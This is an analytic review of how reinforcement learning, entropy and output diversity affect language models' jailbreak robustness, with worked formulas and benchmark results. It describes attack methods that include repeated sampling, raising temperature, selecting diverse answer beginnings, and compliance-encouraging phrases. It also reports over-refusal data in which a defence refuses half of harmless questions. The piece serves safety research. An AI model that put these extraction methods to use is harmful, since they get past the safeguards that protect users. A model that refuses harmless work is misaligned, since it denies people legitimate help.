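# Output diversity from reinforcement learning and the jailbreak robustness of language models

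## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models learn from text that includes much harmful material, and without further training they will often reproduce it on request. Developers therefore use safety training to teach models to refuse requests for things like malware or weapon instructions. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rewards some of them, and an update makes the rewarded ones more likely. A jailbreak is an input or a querying strategy that gets a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer. RL also usually makes a model's answers less varied, as *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) report. Researchers disagree about whether variety makes a model easier or harder to jailbreak.

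One prediction, the exploration argument, rests on the fact that RL directly corrects only the answers a model produces during training. A model that produces a wide range of answers will give more of its harmful ones, which then score badly and become less likely. If the model instead gives the same refusal every time, there is nothing to correct, and its other possible answers stay about as likely as they were before.

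The rival prediction, the tail argument, is about the model after training. If the model spreads its probability over many different answers, some of them may be harmful, and an attacker who asks enough times will eventually get one.

### The published claims

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences, says directly that low diversity is bad for security. It describes a "preference collapse" in models trained on human preferences, with the effect of "reducing response diversity and weakening robustness to novel jailbreaks". Its only reference for this is *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024).

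That paper does not test the claim, since Xiao and colleagues did not attack the models. They ask whether a model trained on human preferences keeps minority preferences in proportion, and they use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the model drops them almost entirely. They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B and measured how far each model's preferences departed from those in the reward, along with answer length, perplexity, entropy and distance from the starting model. Their results also do not show a simple link between preference collapse and low diversity. On Llama-2-7B, their proposed remedy reduced the preference mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57, but entropy, their measure of output diversity, also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79.

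Wong and colleagues ran jailbreak experiments, but they tested other defences and used deterministic decoding, which returns one fixed answer per prompt. Output diversity therefore could not have affected their results. The claim about novel jailbreaks is a conjecture supported by a citation.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) first give the model only light imitation training, so that its samples are still varied when RL begins. They credit this with "higher diversity and exploration for better safety".

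*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) states the tail argument most clearly. Hajra and colleagues argue that safety tuning typically leaves dangerous knowledge in the model's parameters, so harmful answers become improbable but not impossible, and enough sufficiently varied samples will include them. They also argue that varied harmful answers are more useful for further safety training than near-duplicates. These views are compatible because the trainer wants to find harmful answers, while the user of the finished model should not be able to.

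### How training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate fixed example answers. In safety training, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals. SFT involves no exploration because the model doesn't generate its own answers during training.

In RL fine-tuning the model samples its own answers and the update moves it towards those that a reward scores highly. The reward can come from a rule, a moderation classifier or a reward model, which is a network that has learned from human comparisons which of two answers people tend to prefer. RL with a reward model of this kind goes by the name RL from human feedback (RLHF). Its usual objective, in the form that Xiao and colleagues give, is to maximise

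E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the model π has sampled, r the reward and π_ref the model as it stood before RL. The KL term measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. Developers include this KL penalty because a model that chases the reward without restraint tends to exploit the reward's mistakes.

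Preference training does not use a reward model. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other (*Where to Start Alignment?*, 2025). In the standard version, developers collect the pairs before training starts, so here too the model does not explore while it learns. According to *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), SFT needs human-annotated answers, DPO needs preference pairs, and RLHF needs a reward model.

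Both Shen's group and Kim's do their RL with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Earlier RL methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an answer the model should be expected to give. GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, the reward scores them, and each answer i receives an advantage:

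A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. For example, a model might give eight answers to a harmful request, with a reward of 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer. If two of the eight are refusals, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each refusal has an advantage of +1.73 and each harmful answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are harmful, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

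The same thing happens when all eight are refusals. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO treats these two groups the same, and that neither pushes the model towards safer answers. GRPO therefore depends on variety within the group. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often run it with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group.

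### Scoring attacks and refusals

Jailbreaks include strings of odd characters that an algorithm has optimised against the model, requests that a second model keeps rewriting, and repeated attempts at the same request. To count successes, researchers need a judge, which is a model or rule that decides whether an answer is harmful. Chen, Zhang and colleagues checked how much the choice of judge matters by scoring nine versions of the model Qwen3-8B with the classifier Llama-Guard-3, with GPT-6 and with human annotators. Changing the judge moved a version's overall safety error by at most 2.3 percentage points. That is small compared with the gap between the best and worst versions, but enough to change the order of versions with similar scores. For example, Llama-Guard-3 and the humans rated a model trained on the SFT dataset STAR-1 slightly safer than one trained with plain GRPO, while GPT-6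 rated it slightly less safe.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that succeed with one attempt. ASR@N is the share that succeed at least once in N attempts. Defense success rate (DSR) is the share of attacks that fail, so it equals 100% minus ASR for single attempts with the same attacks and judge. But papers often use different attacks. Shen and colleagues average DSR over 20 jailbreak methods, while Kim and colleagues average it over four, all on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours. A DSR of 90% in one of these papers does not necessarily mean a stronger defense than 85% in the other.

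DSR is also easy to raise, since a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Researchers therefore report over-refusal as well, which is the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests, typically questions that only look dangerous. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested an SFT method called DirectRefusal on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It cut harmful answers on the StrongREJECT benchmark from 54% to under 1%, but raised refusals of harmless questions from 0.4% to 50%. *TERM* (2026) plots DSR against over-refusal to show when a defence raises DSR by refusing indiscriminately.

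Repeated attempts need a little probability. Let ρ, the unsafe probability, be the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. The chance that N independent samples are all harmless is (1−ρ)^N, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1−ρ)^N

With ρ = 1% and N = 100, this comes to 63%. A model that answers that prompt safely 99% of the time is therefore more likely than not to fail at least once if someone asks a hundred times. Reducing ρ to 0.1% lowers the figure to just under 10%, but at a thousand attempts it is back to 63%.

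Similar arithmetic makes training harder. Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that if the model refuses with probability p, a GRPO group of G independent answers contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G. For p = 99% and groups of eight, that is under 8%. More than nine groups in ten would consist entirely of refusals and provide no safety signal, while an attacker with a hundred tries would still succeed 63% of the time. The exploration argument is most persuasive here, because anything that makes the rare harmful answers appear more often in training produces more groups with a safety signal.

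### Four things that share a name

Exploration is the range of answers a model tries during RL training, and it stops when training stops. Adding randomness does not guarantee exploration. *EEPO* (2025) describes how GRPO keeps reinforcing whichever kind of answer already dominates. A common remedy, the entropy bonus, spreads probability more evenly but leaves the same kinds of answer most likely.

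Output diversity is how much the finished model's answers to one prompt differ from each other. An attacker who repeatedly samples answers to the same prompt relies only on this diversity.

The variety of attacks in training is a property of what trainers do to the model. It can mean a wide range of hostile prompts or a wide range of disturbances to the model's internal activations. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations until the model misbehaves and then trains it to refuse under the same disturbance. According to the paper, the disturbances in earlier versions keep provoking the same sort of misbehaviour.

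The last term, refusal variety, is the number of different ways a model declines requests. It is one component of output diversity, but changing it alone does not change ρ. A model that always refuses has ρ = 0 whether it uses one stock sentence or a thousand different ones.

One of these can be high while another is low. Chen, Wang and colleagues want the broadest possible range of harmful behaviour in training, and then train the model to refuse all of it, so highly varied attacks could produce a model with very little output diversity. An RL run may explore widely at first and settle on a single refusal by the end. Exploration can also happen among harmful answers. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied plain GRPO to difficult harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers stayed high while those answers became more varied in meaning.

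So evidence about one kind of diversity does not necessarily apply to another. Even if Kim and colleagues are right that exploration during RL improves safety, this would not show that Wong and colleagues are right, because their claim is about the diversity of responses. It would not refute the tail argument either, which is compatible with any amount of exploration as long as ρ ends up low enough.

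### Measuring variety

A toy example helps to keep the measures apart. Suppose a model gives these four answers to a harmful request:

- I can't help with that.
- Sorry, this isn't something I'll assist with.
- No, that request is off limits.
- My answer has to be a refusal.

Distinct-n measures variety in wording by dividing the number of different n-word sequences in the set by the total number. The four answers contain 25 words, of which 23 are different, so distinct-1 is 0.92. No two-word sequence occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 1, the maximum.

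Semantic entropy measures how much a set of answers varies in meaning. The researcher groups answers that mean the same thing into clusters, takes the share p of answers in each cluster, and computes −Σ p log p. All four answers are refusals and fall into one cluster, so their semantic entropy is zero. Chen, Wang and colleagues use this measure because it avoids counting paraphrases as diversity.

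Now replace the set with three copies of "I can't help with that" and one answer that begins "Sure, here are the steps". Counting only those five words of the harmful answer, and using natural logarithms, the scores are:

| | Four reworded refusals | Three identical refusals and one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.56 |
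| Harmful answers | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The safe set would score higher than the other on a measure of diversity in wording, but lower on a measure of diversity in meaning. Neither score measures harm, since four different harmful answers could score high on both.

Embedding distance measures differences in meaning with less computation. A separate model converts each answer into a vector, and the average distance between pairs of vectors is the diversity score. The vectors for the four refusals would probably be close together. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of answers and found a correlation of only 0.417 between embedding similarity and human judgments of similar meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.606. Embedding similarity had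 no significant correlation with judgments of form (how the answers were written).

The gap between wording and meaning also appears outside toy examples. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 language models and found that their answers were similar in meaning but different in wording. The models' similarity score was 0.905 by embeddings and 0.341 by BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. A score of 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs.

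For jailbreaks, the relevant question is narrower and concerns whether the measure separates harmful answers from refusals. Hajra and colleagues used Llama-2-13B-Chat's own activations to embed 1,024 of its answers to harmful prompts, and found that harmful answers mostly formed clusters apart from the safe ones, with occasional overlap. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots. Semantic entropy has the same weakness when researchers build the clusters from embeddings, as Chen, Wang and colleagues do.

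Response entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities rather than from the finished text. At each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability P(v) to every possible next token v (a word or piece of a word), and the entropy at that position is −Σ P(v) log P(v). Shen and colleagues average this over all the tokens of the answer. The average is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token at every position, and 0.69 if it always splits it evenly between two. They treat low response entropy as confidence, and found that the four models they tested were on average more confident when refusing a harmful request than when giving a harmful answer.

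However, a model's response entropy can be low even when it is as likely to comply as to refuse. Suppose a model's first token is "Sorry" or "Sure" with equal probability, and every later token is fully determined by the tokens before it. Over an answer of 100 tokens, its response entropy is 0.69 divided by 100, or about 0.007, which is close to zero. If "Sure" leads to a harmful answer, ρ is still 50%.

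## What the RL objective does to safe and unsafe answers

RL fine-tuning for safety is meant to lower the unsafe probability ρ, and it often lowers output diversity too. These are separate quantities, as shown by calculating which distribution over answers maximizes the usual objective with a KL penalty.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and write π(y) for the model's probability of giving answer y. The objective is then

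Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

and the probabilities have to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint. Differentiating with respect to π(y) and setting the result to zero gives

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranged, log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

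π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best distribution is the old one with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. A smaller β makes the factors differ more.

Suppose that before RL a model responds to a harmful request with a short refusal (probability 0.4), a refusal with an explanation (0.2), an offer of harmless help (0.1) or a harmful answer (0.3). The reward is 1 for the three safe types and 0 for the harmful one, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies each safe probability by exp(5) (about 148) and the harmful one by exp(0) (1), which gives 59.4, 29.7, 14.8 and 0.3. Dividing these by their total gives new probabilities of 0.570, 0.285, 0.142 and 0.0029.

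So ρ falls about a hundredfold, from 30% to 0.29%. The safe types keep their proportions of 4:2:1, which means the variety among safe answers has not changed. Entropy over all four types falls from 1.28 to 0.97 only because the harmful type has almost gone. A researcher who measured only the overall entropy would see a loss of diversity but could not tell where it came from.

This does not depend on the numbers chosen. With a reward of 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones, the optimum always satisfies

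ρ* / (1 − ρ*) = exp(−1/β) · ρ_ref / (1 − ρ_ref)

where ρ_ref is the unsafe probability before RL. Nothing in this equation depends on how the model divides its probability among the safe answers. A model with one stock refusal and a model with a thousand refusals end at the same ρ if they start at the same ρ and train with the same β.

The equation also implies that ρ never reaches zero if it starts above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. The paper presents this as a benefit because it rules out collapse onto a few answers. For safety it is a drawback in principle, but the leftover probability can be tiny. At β = 0.05, the example's ρ would be less than one in a billion.

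### Adding an entropy bonus

Some RL methods also add an entropy bonus α·H(π) to the objective, which pays the model for spreading its probability. *FERPO* (2026) derives the optimum when both terms are present. In the notation used here it is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β))

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the exponent on π_ref is 0.4 and the factor for a safe answer is exp(2), or about 7.4.

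| | Before RL | KL penalty only | KL penalty and entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 40% | 57.0% | 40.8% |
| Refusal with explanation | 20% | 28.5% | 30.9% |
| Harmless help | 10% | 14.2% | 23.4% |
| Harmful answer | 30% | 0.29% | 4.9% |
| Entropy over the four types | 1.28 | 0.97 | 1.22 |

The bonus makes the probabilities of the safe answers more even, but it also makes the harmful answer 17 times as likely as with the KL penalty alone. In a hundred samples, the chance of getting the harmful answer at least once is over 99%, compared with 25% without the bonus.

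Most of the damage comes from the reward's weaker effect, which now separates safe from harmful answers by a factor of 7.4 instead of 148. The bonus also flattens the reference distribution. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) notes that an entropy bonus is the same, up to a constant, as a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, which does not favour safe answers over harmful ones. Flattening happens to help slightly in this example because the harmful answer started out more common than two of the safe ones.

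The entropy bonus is harmful when the model already refuses nearly always. If the safe types stay at 4:2:1 but ρ starts at 1%, the optimum has a ρ of about 0.007% with the KL penalty alone and 1.1% with the entropy bonus. A model that reached the optimum with the bonus would therefore be slightly less safe than before training, even though the reward penalised every harmful answer.

A bonus of 0.3 is large compared with a reward of 1. At α = 0.01, ρ in the original example would be 0.36%, close to the 0.29% without a bonus. But the direction in these examples is clear, and it supports the tail argument. If an entropy bonus is to make a model safer, it has to do so by changing how training proceeds, because it makes the endpoint worse. (Shen and colleagues do the reverse and reward low entropy.)

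### How exploration could help training

The formulas describe the distribution that maximizes the RL objective, and real training may stop well short of it. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, so it needs groups that contain both safe and harmful answers.

In groups of eight, 0.8% of groups are mixed when ρ is 0.1%, 7.7% when it is 1%, and 34% when it is 5%. A group with one harmful answer and seven safe ones gives a strong correction, with an advantage of −2.65 for the harmful answer and +0.38 for each safe one, but such groups are rare when ρ is low.

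In the worked example, a group would be mixed 33% of the time with the entropy bonus and 2.3% of the time without it. Exploration therefore helps most if ρ stays high enough during training for harmful answers to appear, then falls before release. A developer could, for instance, use an entropy bonus early on and remove it later, which would move the optimum from 4.9% back to 0.29%.

The model might not get there. As ρ falls, mixed groups become rare again, so the last part of the reduction is the slowest. In a group of eight refusals the reward has no effect, but the KL penalty still pulls the model towards the reference, which may be less safe. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) leave out the penalty in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, following several earlier groups. With neither a penalty nor a bonus, any distribution that contains only safe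 answers is optimal, however varied those answers are.

The calculation also treats harmful answers as one type. A model might give a common kind of harmful answer 0.9% of the time and a rare kind 0.1% of the time, and the rare kind would then appear in fewer than one training group in a hundred. Correcting the common kind might also make the rare kind less likely, because both depend on the same network. The calculation cannot show whether this happens, because it assumes that each answer's probability can change independently. If it does not happen, exploration has to find each kind of harmful answer separately, which is why Hajra and colleagues search for varied ones.

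### Does RL reduce variety?

The exploration argument assumes that ordinary RL loses variety too early. The classic evidence on variety comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared SFT with RLHF on models built from LLaMA 7B. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. The paper also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. GPT-4 judged answer quality on inputs like those in training and on unfamiliar ones, such as news articles for models trained to summarise Reddit posts.

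RLHF produced better answers than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. There was mixed evidence that it also generalised better, meaning that it lost less quality on unfamiliar inputs. In summarisation, the drop was similar for both methods. By the same measure, RLHF had a clear advantage on instructions with several linked steps, the hardest shift in the study, but not on an easier set of instructions.

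To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. RLHF models gave much less varied summaries of the same post. In a parallel experiment with the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, a length-adjusted version of distinct-n was 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF, and an embedding-based diversity score fell from 0.45 to 0.06. On both measures, the two OPT models' summaries of different posts were equally diverse. In instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity in initial tests. They suspect this is because their measures suit short answers better.

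These results are sometimes relevant to jailbreaks by analogy, since a jailbreak prompt is often unlike anything in safety training. RLHF, the less diverse method, handled unfamiliar inputs at least as well as SFT, which is some evidence against the claim that low diversity weakens robustness to novel attacks. But Kirk and colleagues did not test refusals or attacks, and SFT and RLHF differ in much more than diversity.

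Kirk and colleagues also found that raising β reduced diversity and generally made the summaries worse. This conflicts with the formula for the optimum, under which a larger β should keep the model closer to the more diverse SFT model. Either training had not reached the optimum or something else about training was reducing variety, so the formula does not reliably predict what a particular run will produce.

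GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that the optimum itself is often to blame. They compare two answers under the formula above. The constant Z cancels, leaving

log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common value. At that value, if two answers were equally likely before RL and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better answer becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other. A small difference in reward therefore gives one answer practically all the probability. If the rewards are equal, the ratio of the answers' probabilities stays the same at any β, so an answer that was rare compared with others of equal reward stays rare.

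At small β, a reward model that scores one style of refusal slightly higher than the others would eliminate the others. A classifier that gives every refusal the same score would leave the mix of refusals unchanged. In both cases, harmful answers become extremely unlikely as long as they score lower than refusals. But if the classifier mistakenly scores a harmful answer 0.1 higher than a refusal, the same arithmetic makes the harmful answer dominate.

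In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to output. This fits the idea that RL does not make the less likely answer more common. But with equal rewards, the optimum should keep the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. This can't explain why any run would settle on 2, so some of the collapse must come from the training process.

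Diversity does not always collapse, either. When the same group trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat questions, GRPO lowered the semantic diversity score from 0.220 to 0.193 but raised the score for variety in wording from 0.413 to 0.497. The average number of functionally distinct answers fell only slightly, from 4.01 to 3.96.

Their remedy is to raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make all the good answers equally likely at the optimum. In the worked example, with a KL penalty of 0.2, this gives each of the three safe types 33.3% and lowers ρ from 0.29% to 0.17%. The entropy bonus also evened out the safe answers, but it raised ρ to 4.9% because it rewards variety of every kind. This method raises the reward only for answers above a quality threshold, so it relies on that threshold to exclude harmful answers.

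*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the model gives answers in proportion to their rewards. This would work well if the judge always scored harmful answers zero. But if the judge gave the harmful answer in the worked example a partial score of 0.2, and there were no KL penalty, the model would give that answer 6.25% of the time.

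Researchers also disagree about the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) treats the standard form of the KL divergence as part of the cause of collapse and recommends looking at alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the opposite form, the forward KL, can also lead to collapse, and that β and the relative sizes of rewards and starting probabilities matter more than the choice between the two forms.

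### Keeping entropy high during training

Wang and colleagues explain how individual updates change entropy. If the next-token distribution at one position in an answer has entropy H, then to a first approximation, raising a token's score lowers the entropy when the token's probability is above exp(−H) and raises it when the probability is below. Lowering a token's score has the opposite effects.

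Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. The entropy H is 0.33 nats, and exp(−H) is 0.72. Rewarding "Sorry" lowers the entropy, and so does penalising "Sure". If the model instead began with "Sure" 90% of the time, both updates would raise the entropy until the two tokens were equally likely, and then lower it. Therefore, if a model already refuses most harmful requests, safety training reduces exploration from the first step.

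Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, similarly find that entropy falls under a range of RL algorithms when the answers with high advantages are already likely under the model. They find that rounding error also lowers entropy. Common training software rounds the model's outputs to a 16-bit format, which makes it harder for training to promote unlikely tokens.

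They propose two ways to control entropy. One adjusts the advantages. The other adapts the limits on how far a single update can raise or lower a token's probability, so that entropy stays near a target during training. In their experiments, runs with more total entropy during training tended to have higher test accuracy. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that an agent performs in simulated apps, algorithms whose entropy collapsed early did significantly worse. Entropy differences that appeared only in the last few steps had little effect on performance.

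This pattern supports the exploration argument because it suggests that a model can explore throughout training and become less random at the end without losing the benefit. But these tasks reward finding a correct solution, and one success in several attempts is often useful. In safety training, the model can usually refuse already, and the rare answers that matter are the unsafe ones. Petrenko and colleagues did not measure whether preserving entropy helps remove them.

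### Maximum-entropy RL and robustness

A theorem from robotics and control seems to offer more direct support. Maximum-entropy RL adds an entropy bonus at every step of a task. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this makes the resulting policy robust, meaning that it keeps a guaranteed level of expected reward even if an adversary chooses the worst disturbance from a defined set.

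The theorem covers two kinds of disturbance. The adversary may change the reward function, as long as it doesn't reduce rewards too much. It may also change the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The guarantee for dynamics requires training on a different, pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of the original one. A policy with higher entropy can tolerate larger disturbances, so the entropy bonus has to be fairly large.

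Eysenbach and Levine's robot experiments illustrate the intuition. In one task, a simulated robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. Ordinary RL learned a single route, while maximum-entropy RL learned many. When an obstacle was put in the way, the ordinary policy almost always hit it, while the maximum-entropy policy often went around it. In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and when an adversary moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded.

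For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. The prompt is the initial state. In Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, the adversary can change the rewards and the dynamics but not the distribution of initial states. A jailbreak prompt changes only the initial state, so the theorem does not cover it.

The theorem for dynamics more closely fits an agent that reads web pages or program output. The environment also adds text in that setting, so an attacker who plants instructions in that text changes the dynamics. Even so, the guarantee would hold only for limited changes. The theorem's measure of the size of a change becomes infinite if the attacker always replaces text that the original environment would always have supplied. The theorem also requires every reward to be positive, so harmful answers could not receive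 a reward of 0.

A further problem is that the theorem's guarantee is about expected reward. That is a sensible target for a robot that has to get round an obstacle, because succeeding on most attempts is far better than always failing. But someone who can query a language model repeatedly needs only one harmful answer, and a policy can have a high expected reward while still giving one every hundred attempts. The closest equivalent to the puck's many routes is a model with many ways to refuse, so that if an attack blocks one, the others are still available. That would be a reason to want varied refusals, not a mixture of refusals and harmful answers.

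### Concentrating on the safe answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, attribute successful jailbreaks to the model's failure to concentrate probability on safe answers. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making some object, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker keeps the harmful concept and changes the query. Each harmful concept has a set of harmful answers and a set of safe ones, and a jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of the harmful set reaches a small threshold.

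Their main theorem assumes that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, and that changing the query can move the model's answer distribution by up to a distance ε. The probability that the attacker can find a jailbreak is then at least

1 − γ_s · (1 − Φ)

Φ is between 0 and 1, and gets closer to 1 as ε grows and as harmful answers make up more of the possible answers. The other factor, γ_s, measures how strongly training has concentrated models in a region so safe that the attacker cannot move them out of it. It compares the density of models there with the density they would have if all answer distributions were equally likely.

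Su and colleagues argue that Φ will be close to 1 in practice, because there are many more ways to write a harmful answer than developers could match with safe ones. They call jailbreaks unavoidable under their assumptions. But the bound depends heavily on γ_s. If Φ is 0.998, the attacker's chance of success is at least 99.8% when γ_s is 1, but the lower bound falls to zero when γ_s is 500. The theorem sets no limit on how large γ_s can be, so it shows that weak safety training fails but leaves open whether strong safety training would too.

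The theorem supports the tail argument only in the sense that the model has to concentrate on the set of safe answers, which need not mean a single refusal. Su and colleagues want to enlarge that set, so more variety among safe answers would count in the model's favour.

They trace part of the problem to the KL penalty. The reference model can produce harmful answers, and the penalty keeps the trained model close to it, so those answers remain possible. This is the same property that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents as protection against collapse. Their alternative, E-RLHF, changes the reference for harmful prompts only. The trained model still sees the original prompt x, but the penalty compares it with the reference model's answers to a safer version x_s, for instance the same prompt preceded by a reminder to follow ethical guidelines:

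E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x_s))

In the worked example, suppose the reminder reduces the reference model's ρ from 30% to 10%. With the same reward and β = 0.2, the optimum's ρ falls from 0.29% to 0.07%. The gain comes entirely from a better starting point and needs no exploration.

Su and colleagues tested the idea with DPO, because the same change of reference works there without a reward model. They trained a public SFT model with ordinary DPO and with their version, E-DPO, and evaluated both with 11 methods, from plain harmful requests to optimised attacks. Average ASR was lower with E-DPO than with DPO, at 37.0% against 42.0% on HarmBench and 20.9% against 28.4% on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. Every method was less successful against E-DPO on HarmBench. E-DPO also scored slightly lower on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, with 6.6 against 6.8.

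The change improved safety, but more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still succeeded. The experiment also provides little evidence about diversity, because it used DPO and deterministic decoding and so involved neither exploration nor repeated sampling. It did show that the reference has to change selectively, since adding the reminder to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe.

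## Measuring robustness by sampling many answers

If the tail argument is right, a safety-trained model will fail more often as an attacker samples more answers, or more varied ones. Hajra and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 100 harmful requests from each of four benchmarks: HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. A classifier judged the answers, and ASR@N rose with N on all four benchmarks. With N fixed at 64, it also rose with sampling temperature and top-p.

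Decoding settings determine how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. High temperatures therefore make unlikely tokens more common, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Top-p sampling keeps only enough of the most likely tokens for their combined probability to reach p.

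Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and "Sure" always leads to a harmful answer. Changing only the temperature gives:

| Temperature | ρ | At least one harmful answer in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 95% |

With top-p at 0.95, the probability of "Sorry" alone reaches the threshold, so the software discards "Sure" and the attacker fails no matter how many times they ask.

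The model's weights stay fixed in this example, as they did in Hajra and colleagues' experiment, which varied decoding, not training. The experiment is good evidence that a safety-tuned model can still produce harmful answers that a single sample would usually miss. It doesn't show that training methods that make a model's answers more varied also make it less safe. A higher temperature spreads probability over both safe and harmful answers, much as an entropy bonus does, but training can spread it over only the safe ones.

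A lower temperature isn't always safer, either. If the model in the example began with "Sure" 60% of the time, sampling at T = 0 would give a harmful answer every time.

### Selecting varied answers

Hajra and colleagues also compared ordinary sampling with a method that selects for semantic diversity. They used the same four benchmarks and four models, two from the Llama-2 family and two from the Qwen family. The average ASRs were:

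| Answers per request | Ordinary sampling | Selected for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The selection method has the model write the first 64 tokens of 1,024 answers. It keeps a subset of these beginnings to which the model assigns high probability and whose embeddings are far apart, extends them, and prunes again until 16 or 64 complete answers remain. The method does not use a harmfulness judge to select answers.

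The two columns therefore don't represent equal effort. With the lengths that Hajra and colleagues set, 16 selected answers cost up to 94,000 tokens per request, and 16 ordinary answers of the same maximum length cost about 8,000. When they let the model finish all 1,024 ordinary answers, the average ASR was 0.965, practically the same as for the 64 selected ones. Selecting for diversity is a cheap way of finding harmful answers that a large ordinary sample would also contain. (Hajra and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the answers it found.)

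The results also depend on the model and the request. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, 64 ordinary answers gave an ASR of 0.15 on AdvBench, and 1,024 gave 0.56. When Hajra and colleagues added a short phrase that encourages compliance, 64 ordinary answers gave an ASR of 0.99. A model can therefore have a small ρ on plain requests but a large one on slightly modified requests.

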